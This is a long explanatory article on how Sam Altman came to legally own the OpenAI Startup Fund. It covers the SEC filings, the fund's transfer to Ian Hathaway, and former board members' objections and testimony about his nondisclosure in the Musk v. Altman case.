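# Sam Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund and the board's objections

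## How the fund and OpenAI's board were set up

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund that invests in young AI companies. It has carried OpenAI's name since its launch in 2021, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned it until a filing of 29 March 2024. Former OpenAI board members say that Altman did not tell them this and that they found out by chance in 2023. OpenAI says the arrangement was temporary and involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", in the words of a statement Quartz reprinted.

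The purpose of OpenAI's board and what it means to own a venture fund explain how both sides could be right.

### A nonprofit board over a company with investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI's charter sets out the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and all investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

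OpenAI later added more companies to its structure, but the nonprofit stayed at the top. When the board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) still described the nonprofit as the overall governing body for all its activities. Altman returned to the job less than a week later.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture investors usually buy preferred shares and insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing a startup's management. Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions but had no such say. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, still couldn't tell OpenAI what to do, as Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune three days after Altman's firing. OpenAI had designed its structure this way to keep investors from overriding its mission. The drawback was that no shareholder was in a position to catch what the board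 missed, so the directors had to hear about problems from management or find them on their own.

Six people sat on the board just before the firing. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, whom OpenAI called its independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

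An independent director is generally a board member with no financial tie to the company that could sway their judgment. OpenAI stated a narrower test, saying that its independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". Holding no equity can't have been enough on its own, since Altman has repeatedly said that he holds none either, and OpenAI did not list him as independent, presumably because he ran the company.

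The share of board members from outside the company had also shrunk, from five of eight in March 2019 to three of six by November 2023. OpenAI's announcement of Altman's firing described the board as majority-independent, which was true of the four directors who remained after he and Brockman left the board.

OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule for directors also bears on the fund. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, OpenAI LP, at any one time, and only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Because the published wording covered only stakes in OpenAI LP, controlling a separate business that took help from OpenAI would not bar a director from voting. OpenAI's internal documents may well have gone further, but under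 a rule like this one, the other directors would depend on their colleague to tell them about the separate business.

### What it means to own a venture fund

A venture fund pools other people's money and uses it to buy shares in young companies. The people and firms who supply the money are called limited partners. They commit a sum and hand it over as the fund asks for it, but they don't run the fund.

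The general partner (GP) decides which companies to back, how much to pay and when to sell. A GP is usually a company set up for the purpose, so whoever controls that company controls the fund. A separate management company normally employs the staff and pays for the office. The OpenAI Startup Fund has this structure. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing, lists the management company (OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC), the GP (OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, L.L.C.) and the pool of money (OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P.) as separate clients of OpenAI's lawyers.

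Owning a fund can therefore mean two things. Nearly all the money in a fund belongs to the limited partners, but someone who owns the GP can control all of it while having almost no money of their own in the fund. In the dispute over Altman, "legal ownership" has the second meaning, which is being the owner on record and having the control that comes with it.

OpenAI LP, OpenAI's main company, was structured like the fund, with the nonprofit as general partner and investors and employees as limited partners. OpenAI had deliberately given the nonprofit control of its main company, but Altman held the controlling position at the fund.

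Venture fund managers are usually paid for their work. They can make money from a fund in three ways: a return on their own investment, a yearly management fee, and carried interest, which is a share of the profit. Any of these is a financial interest in the fund. Customary terms are a 2% yearly fee and 20% carried interest. The example below applies these customary terms, not the fund's actual ones, to $175 million, the size this fund reached.

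- The fee is 2% of $175 million, or $3.5 million a year. The manager collects it whether the investments do well or badly.
- If the money doubles, the profit is $175 million, and 20% of that is $35 million. The limited partners keep the other $140 million of profit and get their original $175 million back.
- If the fund only breaks even, there is no profit to share and the carried interest is zero.

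(Real funds complicate this. The fee eats into the money available for investing, for one thing.)

If the person who controls the fund waives the fee and the carried interest and invests none of his own money, he neither gains nor loses money on the fund's performance. He still chooses the investments, so he can fund one founder and turn down her competitor. The limited partners, who agreed to be passive, mostly have to accept his decisions.

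OpenAI says Altman was in roughly that position. Massa and Galpotthawela (2024), in *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune*, reported that he owned more than 75% of the fund, according to regulatory filings. An OpenAI spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, told them that Altman had invested none of his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains. The two statements are compatible, because owning "more than 75%" of the fund need not mean owning three quarters of its $175 million, all of which was other people's money by Sharpe's account. The reporters also traced $1.2 billion of Altman's wealth to a group of other venture funds under variations of the name Hydrazine Capital.

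A record of legal ownership doesn't show whether the owner has a financial interest. The agreement between the general partner and the limited partners would be the place to look, but funds customarily keep these agreements private. Even if the owner waived any financial interest completely, control of the fund would still have value. Early money from a fund with OpenAI's name on it is a considerable favour to a young AI company, and the person who hands it out gets goodwill and a close view of what the startup is building. These benefits don't count as a financial interest, but a board might still want to know who has them.

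### The launch and the backers

OpenAI announced the $100 million fund in May 2021. (Axios, in *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), dates the launch to late 2021, possibly because a fund can take months to start investing after it is announced.) VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI managed the fund and that Microsoft and other partners had put in the money. Altman said it would make "big, early bets" on a few companies, probably no more than ten, in fields such as health care, climate change and education.

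Altman's description of the fund later became a point of contention. Axios quotes him as having once called it a "corporate venture fund". AI Business, in *OpenAI launches $100m fund for startups with "big AI ideas"* (2021), reports him saying that it was not a typical corporate venture fund, but comments that it sounded typical enough. A company usually owns its corporate venture fund and supplies the money, so even the phrase "not a typical corporate venture fund" would lead most listeners to assume that OpenAI owned this one. The fund was untypical because OpenAI neither owned it nor had money in it.

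Neither OpenAI's page about the fund nor the later description on the fund's own website included the name of an owner. On the October 2022 version of its page, *Investing in startups with big ideas about AI*, OpenAI wrote that a dedicated team managed the fund, "including members of OpenAI leadership and technical staff", and that the investors were Microsoft and other OpenAI partners. OpenAI did not list itself as an investor. The fund's website later gave its size as $175 million and added that "OpenAI itself is not an investor". By then, the description of the team no longer mentioned OpenAI's leadership.

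In practice, the fund was more Altman's than its branding suggested. *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, from Reuters, reports that he raised the money from the outside limited partners himself and made the investment decisions. Other people also worked on the deals, chiefly Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner in the fund from the start and took control of it in 2024.

As a limited partner, Microsoft presumably knew, or could easily have found out, who controlled the fund, because limited partners ordinarily sign an agreement with a fund's general partner. But Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. The directors who voted were not investors in the fund and had no such agreement to read.

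The investor directory Everything Startups, which is not a strong source, lists a second fund in which OpenAI is reportedly the only investor. If that is right, OpenAI has since moved towards the ordinary corporate model.

### What the companies received

Companies that the fund chose got money, early access to future OpenAI systems, help from the fund's team, and credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. For a startup building a product on a language model, early access may have been worth more than the investment, because it could design for the next model while competitors were still working with the current one.

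The Information reported that OpenAI was using these perks to win deals, and that the strategy could tie a generation of young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. By then the fund had backed at least 16 companies, well over Altman's ten, and OpenAI had just started Converge, an accelerator that gives very young startups money and support for a short period. According to Everything Startups, the fund's companies don't have to build on OpenAI's technology.

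OpenAI supplied the name, the early access and some of its people's time. Microsoft and the other limited partners supplied the money and, on ordinary terms, would take most of the profit. OpenAI had invested nothing, so it had no investor's share to collect. It would have gained indirectly, as more companies built on its models and it learned something early about what those companies needed. That trade was defensible for an organisation that wanted every dollar it could raise for computing. A nonprofit's board might also reasonably want to review it, because Altman both ran OpenAI, which provided the access, and controlled the fund, which chose who received it.

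The fund's best-known holdings include Descript, which makes software for editing audio and video; Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. The fund led Anysphere's $8 million seed round in October 2023, a month before the board fired Altman. It also backed the language-learning app Speak and Ambience Healthcare, whose software writes up doctors' notes.

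Some of these investments did well. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund*, the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets by the time Hathaway took over, compared with $175 million in commitments a year earlier. Part of the difference may be new money, and gains on private companies exist only on paper until somebody sells. If the whole $150 million were profit, a manager on customary terms would have received about $30 million in carried interest, but by OpenAI's account Altman would have received none.

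## What the securities filings and OpenAI's statements show

On 15 February 2024, three months after Altman's firing, Axios reported that federal securities filings showed him as the fund's owner. OpenAI confirmed this, and a spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that the easiest way, "due to our structure", was to put the fund "in Sam's name". The spokesperson said OpenAI had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

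Wanting a quick start is a plausible reason for Altman to have owned the fund in 2021. OpenAI would otherwise have had to decide whether the nonprofit or the capped-profit company should own a fund that held other people's money, and that decision might well have gone to the board. But a quick start doesn't explain why Altman still owned the fund in 2024. OpenAI (2025) confirmed, in answering a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, that the fund's companies dated from July 2021, so the "temporary" arrangement had lasted about two and a half years when Axios asked about it.

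Some evidence from before the firing supports OpenAI's account. Clark reported in *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?*, apparently written in spring 2023, that OpenAI was looking for an experienced venture capitalist to run the fund. OpenAI's representatives had told several investors that a second, much larger fund was coming. The search suggests that OpenAI did not expect Altman to run the fund indefinitely. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because a firm can hire someone to pick a fund's investments without changing who owns the fund.

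Axios also asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract prevented it. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. It replied that it might need to re-examine its governance structure before changing the fund, and that a new board had to be in place first.

Legal ownership matters because a board that fires its chief executive doesn't gain control of a separate company he owns. Unless a contract gave OpenAI the right to take the fund back, Altman could have left with control of $175 million and stakes in a group of promising AI startups. OpenAI would still have had some leverage, since it could presumably have withdrawn its name and the early access to its models. The limited partners might have had a right to remove the general partner, as many fund agreements allow. Altman was presumably still the fund's legal owner during the five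 days in November 2023 when he was out of his job.

### What "more than 75%" refers to

Investment advisers in the United States use a public form, Form ADV, to tell the SEC who owns and controls them. Many venture fund managers are exempt from full registration, but they still have to file parts of the form, including the pages on ownership.

The fund's adviser is its management company, which has the firm number 318221. FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC*, a profile in a commercial database of investment firms, dates the company's registration to 20 December 2021. The profile describes the owners only as a US entity and an individual.

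An adviser lists its own owners in one part of Form ADV and the funds it manages in another. For each owner, it selects a percentage band rather than giving an exact figure, and the highest band is "75% or more". For each fund, it gives the gross assets and the number of people with a stake.

Massa and Galpotthawela wrote that Altman owned more than 75% of "the fund", which closely matches the form's highest ownership band for an adviser's owners. The figure therefore almost certainly describes his share of the management company rather than the fund itself. FINTRX's entry doesn't give percentages, so this reading is based on how the form works.

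Three quarters of the fund's $175 million would be about $131 million, while three quarters of the management company is worth only a share of what the company earns, which could be nothing if it charges no fee or spends the whole fee on salaries and rent. A 75% share of the management company is still more than enough for control, because the SEC presumes that anyone with 25% or more of a firm's voting rights controls it.

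### When Altman's name became public

Altman's name was on the public record well before 2023. A fund that raises money privately has to notify the SEC by filing a Form D. The fund database VCBeast, which summarises these notices, dates the OpenAI Startup Fund's first sale to October 2021 and reports that Altman was the only person named on the original filing. Free Startup Funding Database's *OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P* (2021), also compiled from SEC data, gives a filing date of 29 October 2021 and lists Altman alone under general partners.

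Form D requires a fund to list its executives, directors and promoters, but not its owners. The fund also gave OpenAI's San Francisco office as its address, so a reader could easily have assumed that Altman was acting for OpenAI as its chief executive.

Form ADV is clearer about Altman's ownership. *OpenAI Startup Fund: GP Hallucination*, published by the investing newsletter Non-GAAP in March 2024, checked Axios's report against the adviser's form and found that the form supported Altman's ownership and control. The form was current as of 30 March 2023. An adviser's first filing also includes the ownership pages, so Altman's ownership had probably been public since December 2021.

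Altman's ownership was public before the directors learned of it, in the sense that a director who looked up the management company on the SEC's website could have found his name. But OpenAI's descriptions of the fund gave directors no reason to look. The filings are evidence against the idea that Altman kept his ownership secret from everybody. They don't show that he was open with the board, because the law required the management company to file them regardless of what he told the other directors.

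The fund's state records from 2023 are much less reliable. In April 2023 someone filed documents with California's Secretary of State naming a new company, Vespers Inc., as manager of the fund's general partner. The documents also named a "Mr. Vespers", who seems not to exist, as the general partner's new chief executive. Business Insider's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024) reports that one address on the documents was a housing complex in Santa Ana. OpenAI's spokesperson, Madhav Dutt, said the documents were fabricated and that OpenAI learned of them from a journalist in July 2023.

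Non-GAAP suspected instead that Vespers was a front for hidden transactions, but offered no direct evidence and conceded that it might be wrong. Its own research fits OpenAI's account at least as well. On 24 May 2023, while California's records still showed Vespers in charge, the fund sent the SEC an updated Form D that called Altman "Manager of the General Partner". A further California filing in August removed Vespers. States often accept business filings without checking who sent them, so a single filing is weak evidence of who controls a company. The evidence for Altman's ownership is much stronger because OpenAI confirmed what the SEC filings showed.

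### The transfer to Ian Hathaway

In a filing dated 29 March 2024, the fund's managers told the SEC that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Control had gone to Hathaway. Axios's Dan Primack reported the change on 1 April. According to Quartz, OpenAI repeated to Axios that the original arrangement had been temporary and involved no personal investment or financial interest for Altman, and added that the change "provides further clarity".

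The late March filing shows that the transfer was complete by then, but it may have happened earlier. Advisers must update Form ADV within 90 days of the end of their financial year, so a firm with a December year-end would be filing in late March anyway.

Hathaway's role seems to have grown already by then. On 5 December 2023, less than three weeks after the firing, OpenAI formed the first of several side vehicles, small separate funds for investing more in individual companies. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) entry for this vehicle has a filing date of 2 February 2024, about two weeks before Axios's article. According to Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, a collection of findings from public filings, Hathaway signed for this vehicle and the five that followed, and Altman's name is on none of them.

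If that is right, Altman had stepped back from at least the fund's new business before the press took an interest. Ithildin infers that the vehicles were part of a reorganisation after the firing. They may simply have been set up to buy more of a company the fund already owned, as venture funds often do when a company is doing well.

According to OpenAI's statement about Altman's finances, he neither put his own money into the fund nor had a right to its profits or fees. Steve Sharpe, another spokesperson, had told Massa and Galpotthawela much the same a month earlier. OpenAI did not say in either statement who would receive the carried interest instead. It could have gone to Hathaway and his team, or the limited partners might have kept all the profit. The fund's agreements would show how profits were to be divided, but OpenAI has not published them.

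### Why the extra $150 million is not simply profit

The fund has gross assets of more than $325 million but only $175 million in commitments, probably mostly because the estimated value of its startups rose. New investors can't account for much of the difference, because the fund had sold its whole offering by May 2023, according to VCBeast.

The gross assets figure is easy to misread because advisers add the estimated value of the investments to any money that the limited partners have promised but not yet paid. Suppose the partners had paid in $100 million of their $175 million, and the startups bought with it were now worth $250 million. (The $100 million and $250 million are invented, since the real split is not public.) The managers would report $250 million plus the unpaid $75 million, or $325 million.

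The $150 million gain in that example depends on how the startups are valued, which is usually based on the price investors paid in each startup's latest funding round. The fund may get much less when it sells. "Gross" also means the managers have not subtracted any debts. Nobody can collect carried interest on such a gain until the fund sells shares or distributes them to its investors, which can take ten years.

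### What OpenAI told the court

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and many related companies, including the fund, its general partner and its management company. All of these defendants filed a joint answer on 9 April 2025, a court document in which defendants admit or deny each accusation.

OpenAI admitted that the fund's management company was formed on 16 July 2021, and the general partner and the fund itself on 28 July. It denied nearly everything else that Musk's lawyers alleged about the fund.

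| What Musk's lawyers alleged | Response | What the response leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman named himself manager of the fund, which raised $175.25 million and in which Microsoft holds a significant interest | Denied | Which part is wrong |
| Altman controls the fund and stands to profit from its association with OpenAI | Denied | Whether he controlled it before 2024 |
| Altman deliberately withheld information and lied about his holdings to keep the board from discovering his conflicts of interest | Denied | Whether he told the board that he owned the fund |

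The first denial looks strange because the fund's own Form D filing with the SEC also gives the $175.25 million figure. But the allegation combined several claims, and OpenAI's lawyers may have denied it because the form lists Altman as manager of the general partner, not of the fund. Under federal court rules, defendants are supposed to admit whatever part of an allegation is true. OpenAI did so for the previous sentence of the same paragraph, but it denied this entire sentence without explaining why.

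The second allegation was in the present tense, that Altman "controls" the fund. By April 2025 Hathaway had controlled it for a year, so OpenAI could deny the allegation without retracting anything it had told Axios. The denial that Altman stood to profit is more useful, because it repeats in court what the spokespeople had told reporters. But it is a statement by lawyers and not sworn evidence, unlike Altman's 2026 testimony.

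The third allegation concerns the board directly. Altman could truthfully deny that he "deliberately withheld" his ownership and "lied" even if he had simply never brought it up, so the denial is not a claim that he told the directors.

### Who controls the fund now

Hathaway was still in charge in 2026, as far as public sources show. He is the only contact on FINTRX's profile of the management company. He is also the named general partner of a second fund, which made its first sale on 11 August 2026 and raised $400 million, according to VCBeast.

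The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reports that all of this money came from OpenAI's own balance sheet, but that doesn't establish who owns the second fund's general partner. Hathaway may own it himself or run it for OpenAI, and his name on a Form D doesn't show which.

The public record also contains little about who benefits from the first fund. Non-GAAP noticed that the fund's managers reported 14 investors on Form D in May 2023, while the Form ADV from two months earlier listed 742 beneficial owners. One of the 14 might be a pooled vehicle for hundreds of people, such as employees, but the newsletter found no explanation. Neither form covers how the fund's managers and investors share the profit, or what Altman told OpenAI's directors. Evidence of what he told them has to come from the people who were on the board.

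## What former directors and Altman have said

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, spoke about the fund in an episode of the podcast *The TED AI Show* released on 28 May 2024. It was her first long interview since the inquiry into the firing closed, according to Fortune (2024). Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying that Altman "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund". She added that he had constantly claimed to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". Altman replied the next day that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events, but he did not mention the fund.

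Axios had already reported Altman's ownership three months earlier. Toner added that he had not told the directors about it. Only the people involved know what Altman told the board in private, but his public statements from 2023 are a partial check on whether he claimed to be independent.

### How Altman described his position in 2023

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, found no public statement in which Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman made a narrower claim at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". He said much the same at a Bloomberg technology conference that year, adding that he already had enough money.

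A person with no equity in OpenAI owns no share of the company but could still have a financial interest in it, for example through a stake in one of its suppliers. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman held stakes in the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, all of which had dealings with OpenAI. A claim to have no financial interest would therefore have been doubtful even without the fund. OpenAI has denied in court that his statements about holding no equity were misleading.

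OpenAI did not list Altman as independent, but by his own account he would have passed its no-equity test for independent directors. Brockman and Sutskever would not have, since Altman later testified that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. Counting Altman, four of the six directors met the test instead of three. His lack of equity also mattered for OpenAI's 2019 rule that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership. If he had held a stake, three of the six directors would have had one, which is not a minority.

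The directors therefore had good reason to care about Altman's finances, and he had good reason to mention that he held no equity. Toner may well have heard him call himself independent in board meetings. The LessWrong post acknowledges this possibility and suggests that she publish examples.

The post's overall judgment on the fund is "shrug". It found no false public claim by Altman, and OpenAI says he had no financial interest in the fund. That is a fair answer to Toner's word "constantly", at least for public statements. It does little to answer her main complaint, because Altman could describe his equity accurately to the Senate and still fail to tell his own board that he owned a fund with the company's name on it. The post concedes that one might have expected him to tell the board, and leaves open whether his silence was a mistake or part of a habit of withholding information.

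### D'Angelo's dinner and the emails that followed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, first sued the company in February 2024. According to Fortune (2026), he accuses Altman and Brockman in *Musk v. Altman* of abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and turning to moneymaking behind his back.

Toner gave a deposition (out-of-court testimony under oath) in 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of her testimony. The technology journalist Alex Heath published highlights from the documents in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

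In a passage that Heath reproduces, Toner said that startup founders and investors at a dinner asked Adam D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. D'Angelo then emailed the board, including Altman and perhaps a few other executives, to understand the structure better. In the exchange that followed, Toner said, the directors learned that Altman was, "as I understand it, the owner of the fund".

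Toner's testimony is stronger evidence than the podcast because she was under oath, named the director who asked, and described emails that either side could produce. D'Angelo would be a better witness to the dinner, since nothing in Toner's account suggests that she was there, but she was on the board that received his email.

Her account also implies, in Altman's favour, that a director got the answer once they asked for it. She did not say who gave it or how quickly.

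Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had published an account of the same discovery in spring 2025, in an excerpt from her book about Altman. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, it draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. Hagey dates the discovery to summer 2023 and does not name the director. In TBPN Digest's (2025) summary, the director "overheard" mention of the fund at a dinner party. This differs slightly from Toner's version, in which people at the dinner asked D'Angelo questions.

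The accounts differ more seriously on timing. Al-Sibai writes that the board learned who owned the fund only after "months of obfuscation". If D'Angelo asked in writing and the executives took months to name the owner, they were evasive about a simple fact. If they answered within days, at worst nobody had volunteered the information. Toner's description of a "back-and-forth" fits either version, but the dates on the emails would show how long the executives took to answer.

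Hagey's account and Toner's deposition agree on the main points, but they may not be independent, because Hagey interviewed insiders and Toner may have been one of them.

### What the directors objected to

The board's first discussion, like the diners' questions, concerned fairness to OpenAI's investors. Toner testified that the directors worried about OpenAI contributing to a fund whose gains might not go to those investors. They also worried about the engineering expertise and time OpenAI was giving to the fund's companies. Altman's failure to disclose his role became a concern after they learned that he owned the fund.

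**Returns that bypassed OpenAI's investors.** It is undisputed that OpenAI had no money in the fund, so the profits would go to the fund's limited partners. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, also reports that the directors were surprised that OpenAI's investors would get none of the profits.

How unfair this was depends on how much the two groups of investors overlapped. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and the fund, and Fortune (2023) found from public filings and a records request that the University of Michigan's endowment had too. These investors could make up through the fund what they lost through OpenAI, though not necessarily in the same proportion. Investors and employees with a stake only in OpenAI could not, and neither could the nonprofit, which was entitled to OpenAI's profits above the cap but had no stake in the fund.

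Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's engineers spend $1 million worth of their time on a startup and raise its value by $20 million. If the fund owns 10% of the startup, its limited partners are $2 million better off on paper. Someone who invested only in OpenAI has helped pay for the engineers but gets a return only if the startup later buys more from OpenAI.

That could still be a good deal for OpenAI, since a successful startup might pay far more than $1 million to use its models. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it was.

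OpenAI's 2022 description of the fund supports the objection about help from its engineers, because it listed members of OpenAI's technical staff as part of the fund's team. The directors could have read this description on OpenAI's website long before the dinner. The public record doesn't show how much time the engineers gave, or whether the fund paid OpenAI for it. A few hours of advice per startup would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size, but lending out a team of engineers for months would.

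Both objections would apply whoever owned the fund, so its transfer to Ian Hathaway in 2024 did not address them. OpenAI's reported decision to supply all the money for the second fund does much more to address the first objection, because the gains would go back to OpenAI.

The third objection, from Toner's testimony, is that Altman had not disclosed a "financial stake" in the fund although he was supposed to be an independent director. She defined an independent director as one with no financial interest in OpenAI. If he had no right to any of the fund's money, the objection as she put it largely fails.

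Another version of the objection concerns control rather than money. The New York Times reported that some directors worried Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", in a passage that Non-GAAP quotes. Fan and Nguyen make a similar criticism. They call it "most troubling" that one person ran both OpenAI and the fund, because the fund's money gave him influence over the deployment of AI among startups as well as over its development. They do not identify a decision that the dual role distorted, but a board would still want to know about such a role before something went wrong.

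Altman also had an obvious opportunity to mention his ownership of the fund. Toner testified that between summer 2022 and April 2023 the board held several detailed discussions about which conflicts of interest were acceptable for directors. The board decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training advanced language models that would compete with OpenAI's.

Owning the fund did not breach the board's agreed standard, so Altman could say that the standard did not require him to mention it. Yet in April 2023, by Toner's account, he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo should perhaps step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors, but it did not train its own models. Altman was therefore asking for a stricter standard than the board had agreed on. If Hagey's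 date is right, the directors learned about Altman's position at the fund only a few months later.

### Altman's testimony

Altman testified about the fund on 12 May 2026, at the trial in Oakland. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, live coverage by Lopatto and Field in The Verge, reports him as saying that he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI. If anyone else on the team had held it, he said, "it would've caused adverse tax consequences".

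Lopatto does not report which tax he meant or who would have had to pay it. Tax rules can depend on who controls two businesses as well as on who gets paid, so a person with a large stake in OpenAI might have caused a tax problem by also controlling the fund, even if that position brought in no money.

Even if correct, the tax explanation covers only why Altman was chosen over OpenAI's other executives, not why the owner had to be an executive. Hathaway had been a partner in the fund since 2021 and took it over in 2024. He may have held OpenAI equity at first, or the limited partners may have wanted a better-known name in charge, but Altman's reported testimony doesn't cover either possibility.

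Altman also testified that he recuses himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest, and leaves those decisions to the companies' boards. This safeguard works only if the board knows about the interest. By Toner's account, OpenAI's directors did not know before D'Angelo's email that Altman owned the fund, so they could not have asked him to recuse himself on that ground from a decision about early access for the fund's companies.

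### Whether the explanations fit together

Altman and OpenAI have explained the arrangement several times. *OpenAI #12*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, summarises the explanation in Hagey's account as "temporary and for tax reasons". In statements to the press in 2024, OpenAI gave speed as the reason and did not mention tax. Tax came up again in Altman's testimony.

| Occasion | Why Altman owned the fund | What he gained |
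|---|---|---|
| 2023, after the board asked (Hagey's account) | Tax reasons; temporary | Altman said he did not benefit, though perhaps only later |
| February and April 2024, statements to Axios | A quick start, and OpenAI's structure made his name the easiest choice; temporary | No personal investment or financial interest |
| May 2026, testimony | Any other executive would have caused tax problems; temporary | He never received any money |

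These explanations differ in emphasis but are compatible. OpenAI could have wanted to start quickly and found that its unusual structure would slow down creating a fund it owned itself. It would then have needed an individual owner, and Altman was the executive whose ownership caused no tax trouble. The phrase "due to our structure", which Axios quoted in February 2024, is vague enough to include a tax problem.

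Hagey's account, published about a year before Altman testified, dates the tax reason to 2023, so his lawyers don't appear to have come up with it for the trial.

"Put it in Sam's name" sounds like a shortcut that nobody thought much about, which is in some tension with the testimony that someone had checked the choice for its tax effects. Whoever checked those effects for every executive presumably also noticed that Altman would become the owner. That makes it harder to believe that the board wasn't told simply because nobody had thought about the ownership.

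All of these explanations are reasons for Altman to own the fund. They don't justify keeping quiet about it, and telling the directors in 2021 would have taken one email. Neither Altman nor OpenAI says in these explanations that he told the board before D'Angelo asked. Altman did testify that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", but he was speaking about his relations with the board generally.

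### "Financial stake" and "no financial interest"

Toner testified in a deposition that Altman had a "financial stake in the fund", which appears to contradict OpenAI's April 2024 statement in Quartz that he had no financial interest.

Toner may have used "stake" to mean ownership. On the podcast she said that Altman "owned" the fund, and in the deposition she moved from "owner" to "financial stake" within a few sentences, without mentioning an investment, a fee or a share of the profits. Someone who learns that a colleague owns a $175 million venture fund would naturally assume he stands to profit from it, because owners of venture funds nearly always do.

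Altman may also have had a right to carried interest at first and given it up later, or never collected it. If he never received any money, as he testified, he did not collect a yearly fee. But he could still have had such a right, because such a young fund would probably have had little profit to distribute by early 2024, when he left. OpenAI's statement that he had no financial interest is broader, since it also rules out a right to future profits, but it was not made under oath.

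The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI is still believable because the SEC was investigating it at the time, which made a false statement a serious risk. Internal documents would presumably show whether Altman had a right to profits. This argument is reasonable, though it does more to rule out an outright lie than careful wording. OpenAI also denied in its 2025 court answer that Altman stood to profit from the fund, which adds some weight to its claim.

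OpenAI's account of the money is more likely to be right than Toner's, because it is specific and consistent while her phrase is imprecise. Her claim about the disclosure is stronger, because it concerns something she experienced as a director.

She described an independent director as having no financial interest "in OpenAI", but the fund was a separate business that OpenAI did not own. Even a right to the fund's profits would have been only an indirect interest in OpenAI, because OpenAI's help could make the fund's companies more valuable.

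### What the jury decided

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* sided with OpenAI and Altman on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the defendants' lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plan for a for-profit company, and that he sued after the legal deadline. A verdict on those grounds doesn't decide whether Altman told the board that he owned the fund, or whether he had a right to any of its profits.

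The jurors watched video of Toner's deposition, and she was one of several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. They could accept everything she said about him and still find that Musk had sued too late, so their finding doesn't mean that they believed Altman rather than her. Musk has said he will appeal.

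## The fund's part in the firing and in the WilmerHale review

When the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, the only reason it gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement, which OpenAI published that day, included no examples.

Altman's silence about owning the fund would fit that description, as would most of the other conduct that former directors have complained about since. The four directors who voted to fire him may have differed on how much each complaint mattered.

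### From the discovery to the vote

If Keach Hagey is right that the directors learned of Altman's ownership in summer 2023, they fired him roughly three to five months later. The three independent directors held only half of the board's votes and couldn't have fired him over it without Sutskever, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean they thought the discovery was minor.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". By Hagey's timeline, Sutskever began considering it before the board found out who owned the fund, so the fund can't be what first turned him against Altman. It may still have made the independent directors more willing to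 listen to him.

Before the vote, Sutskever sent those three directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

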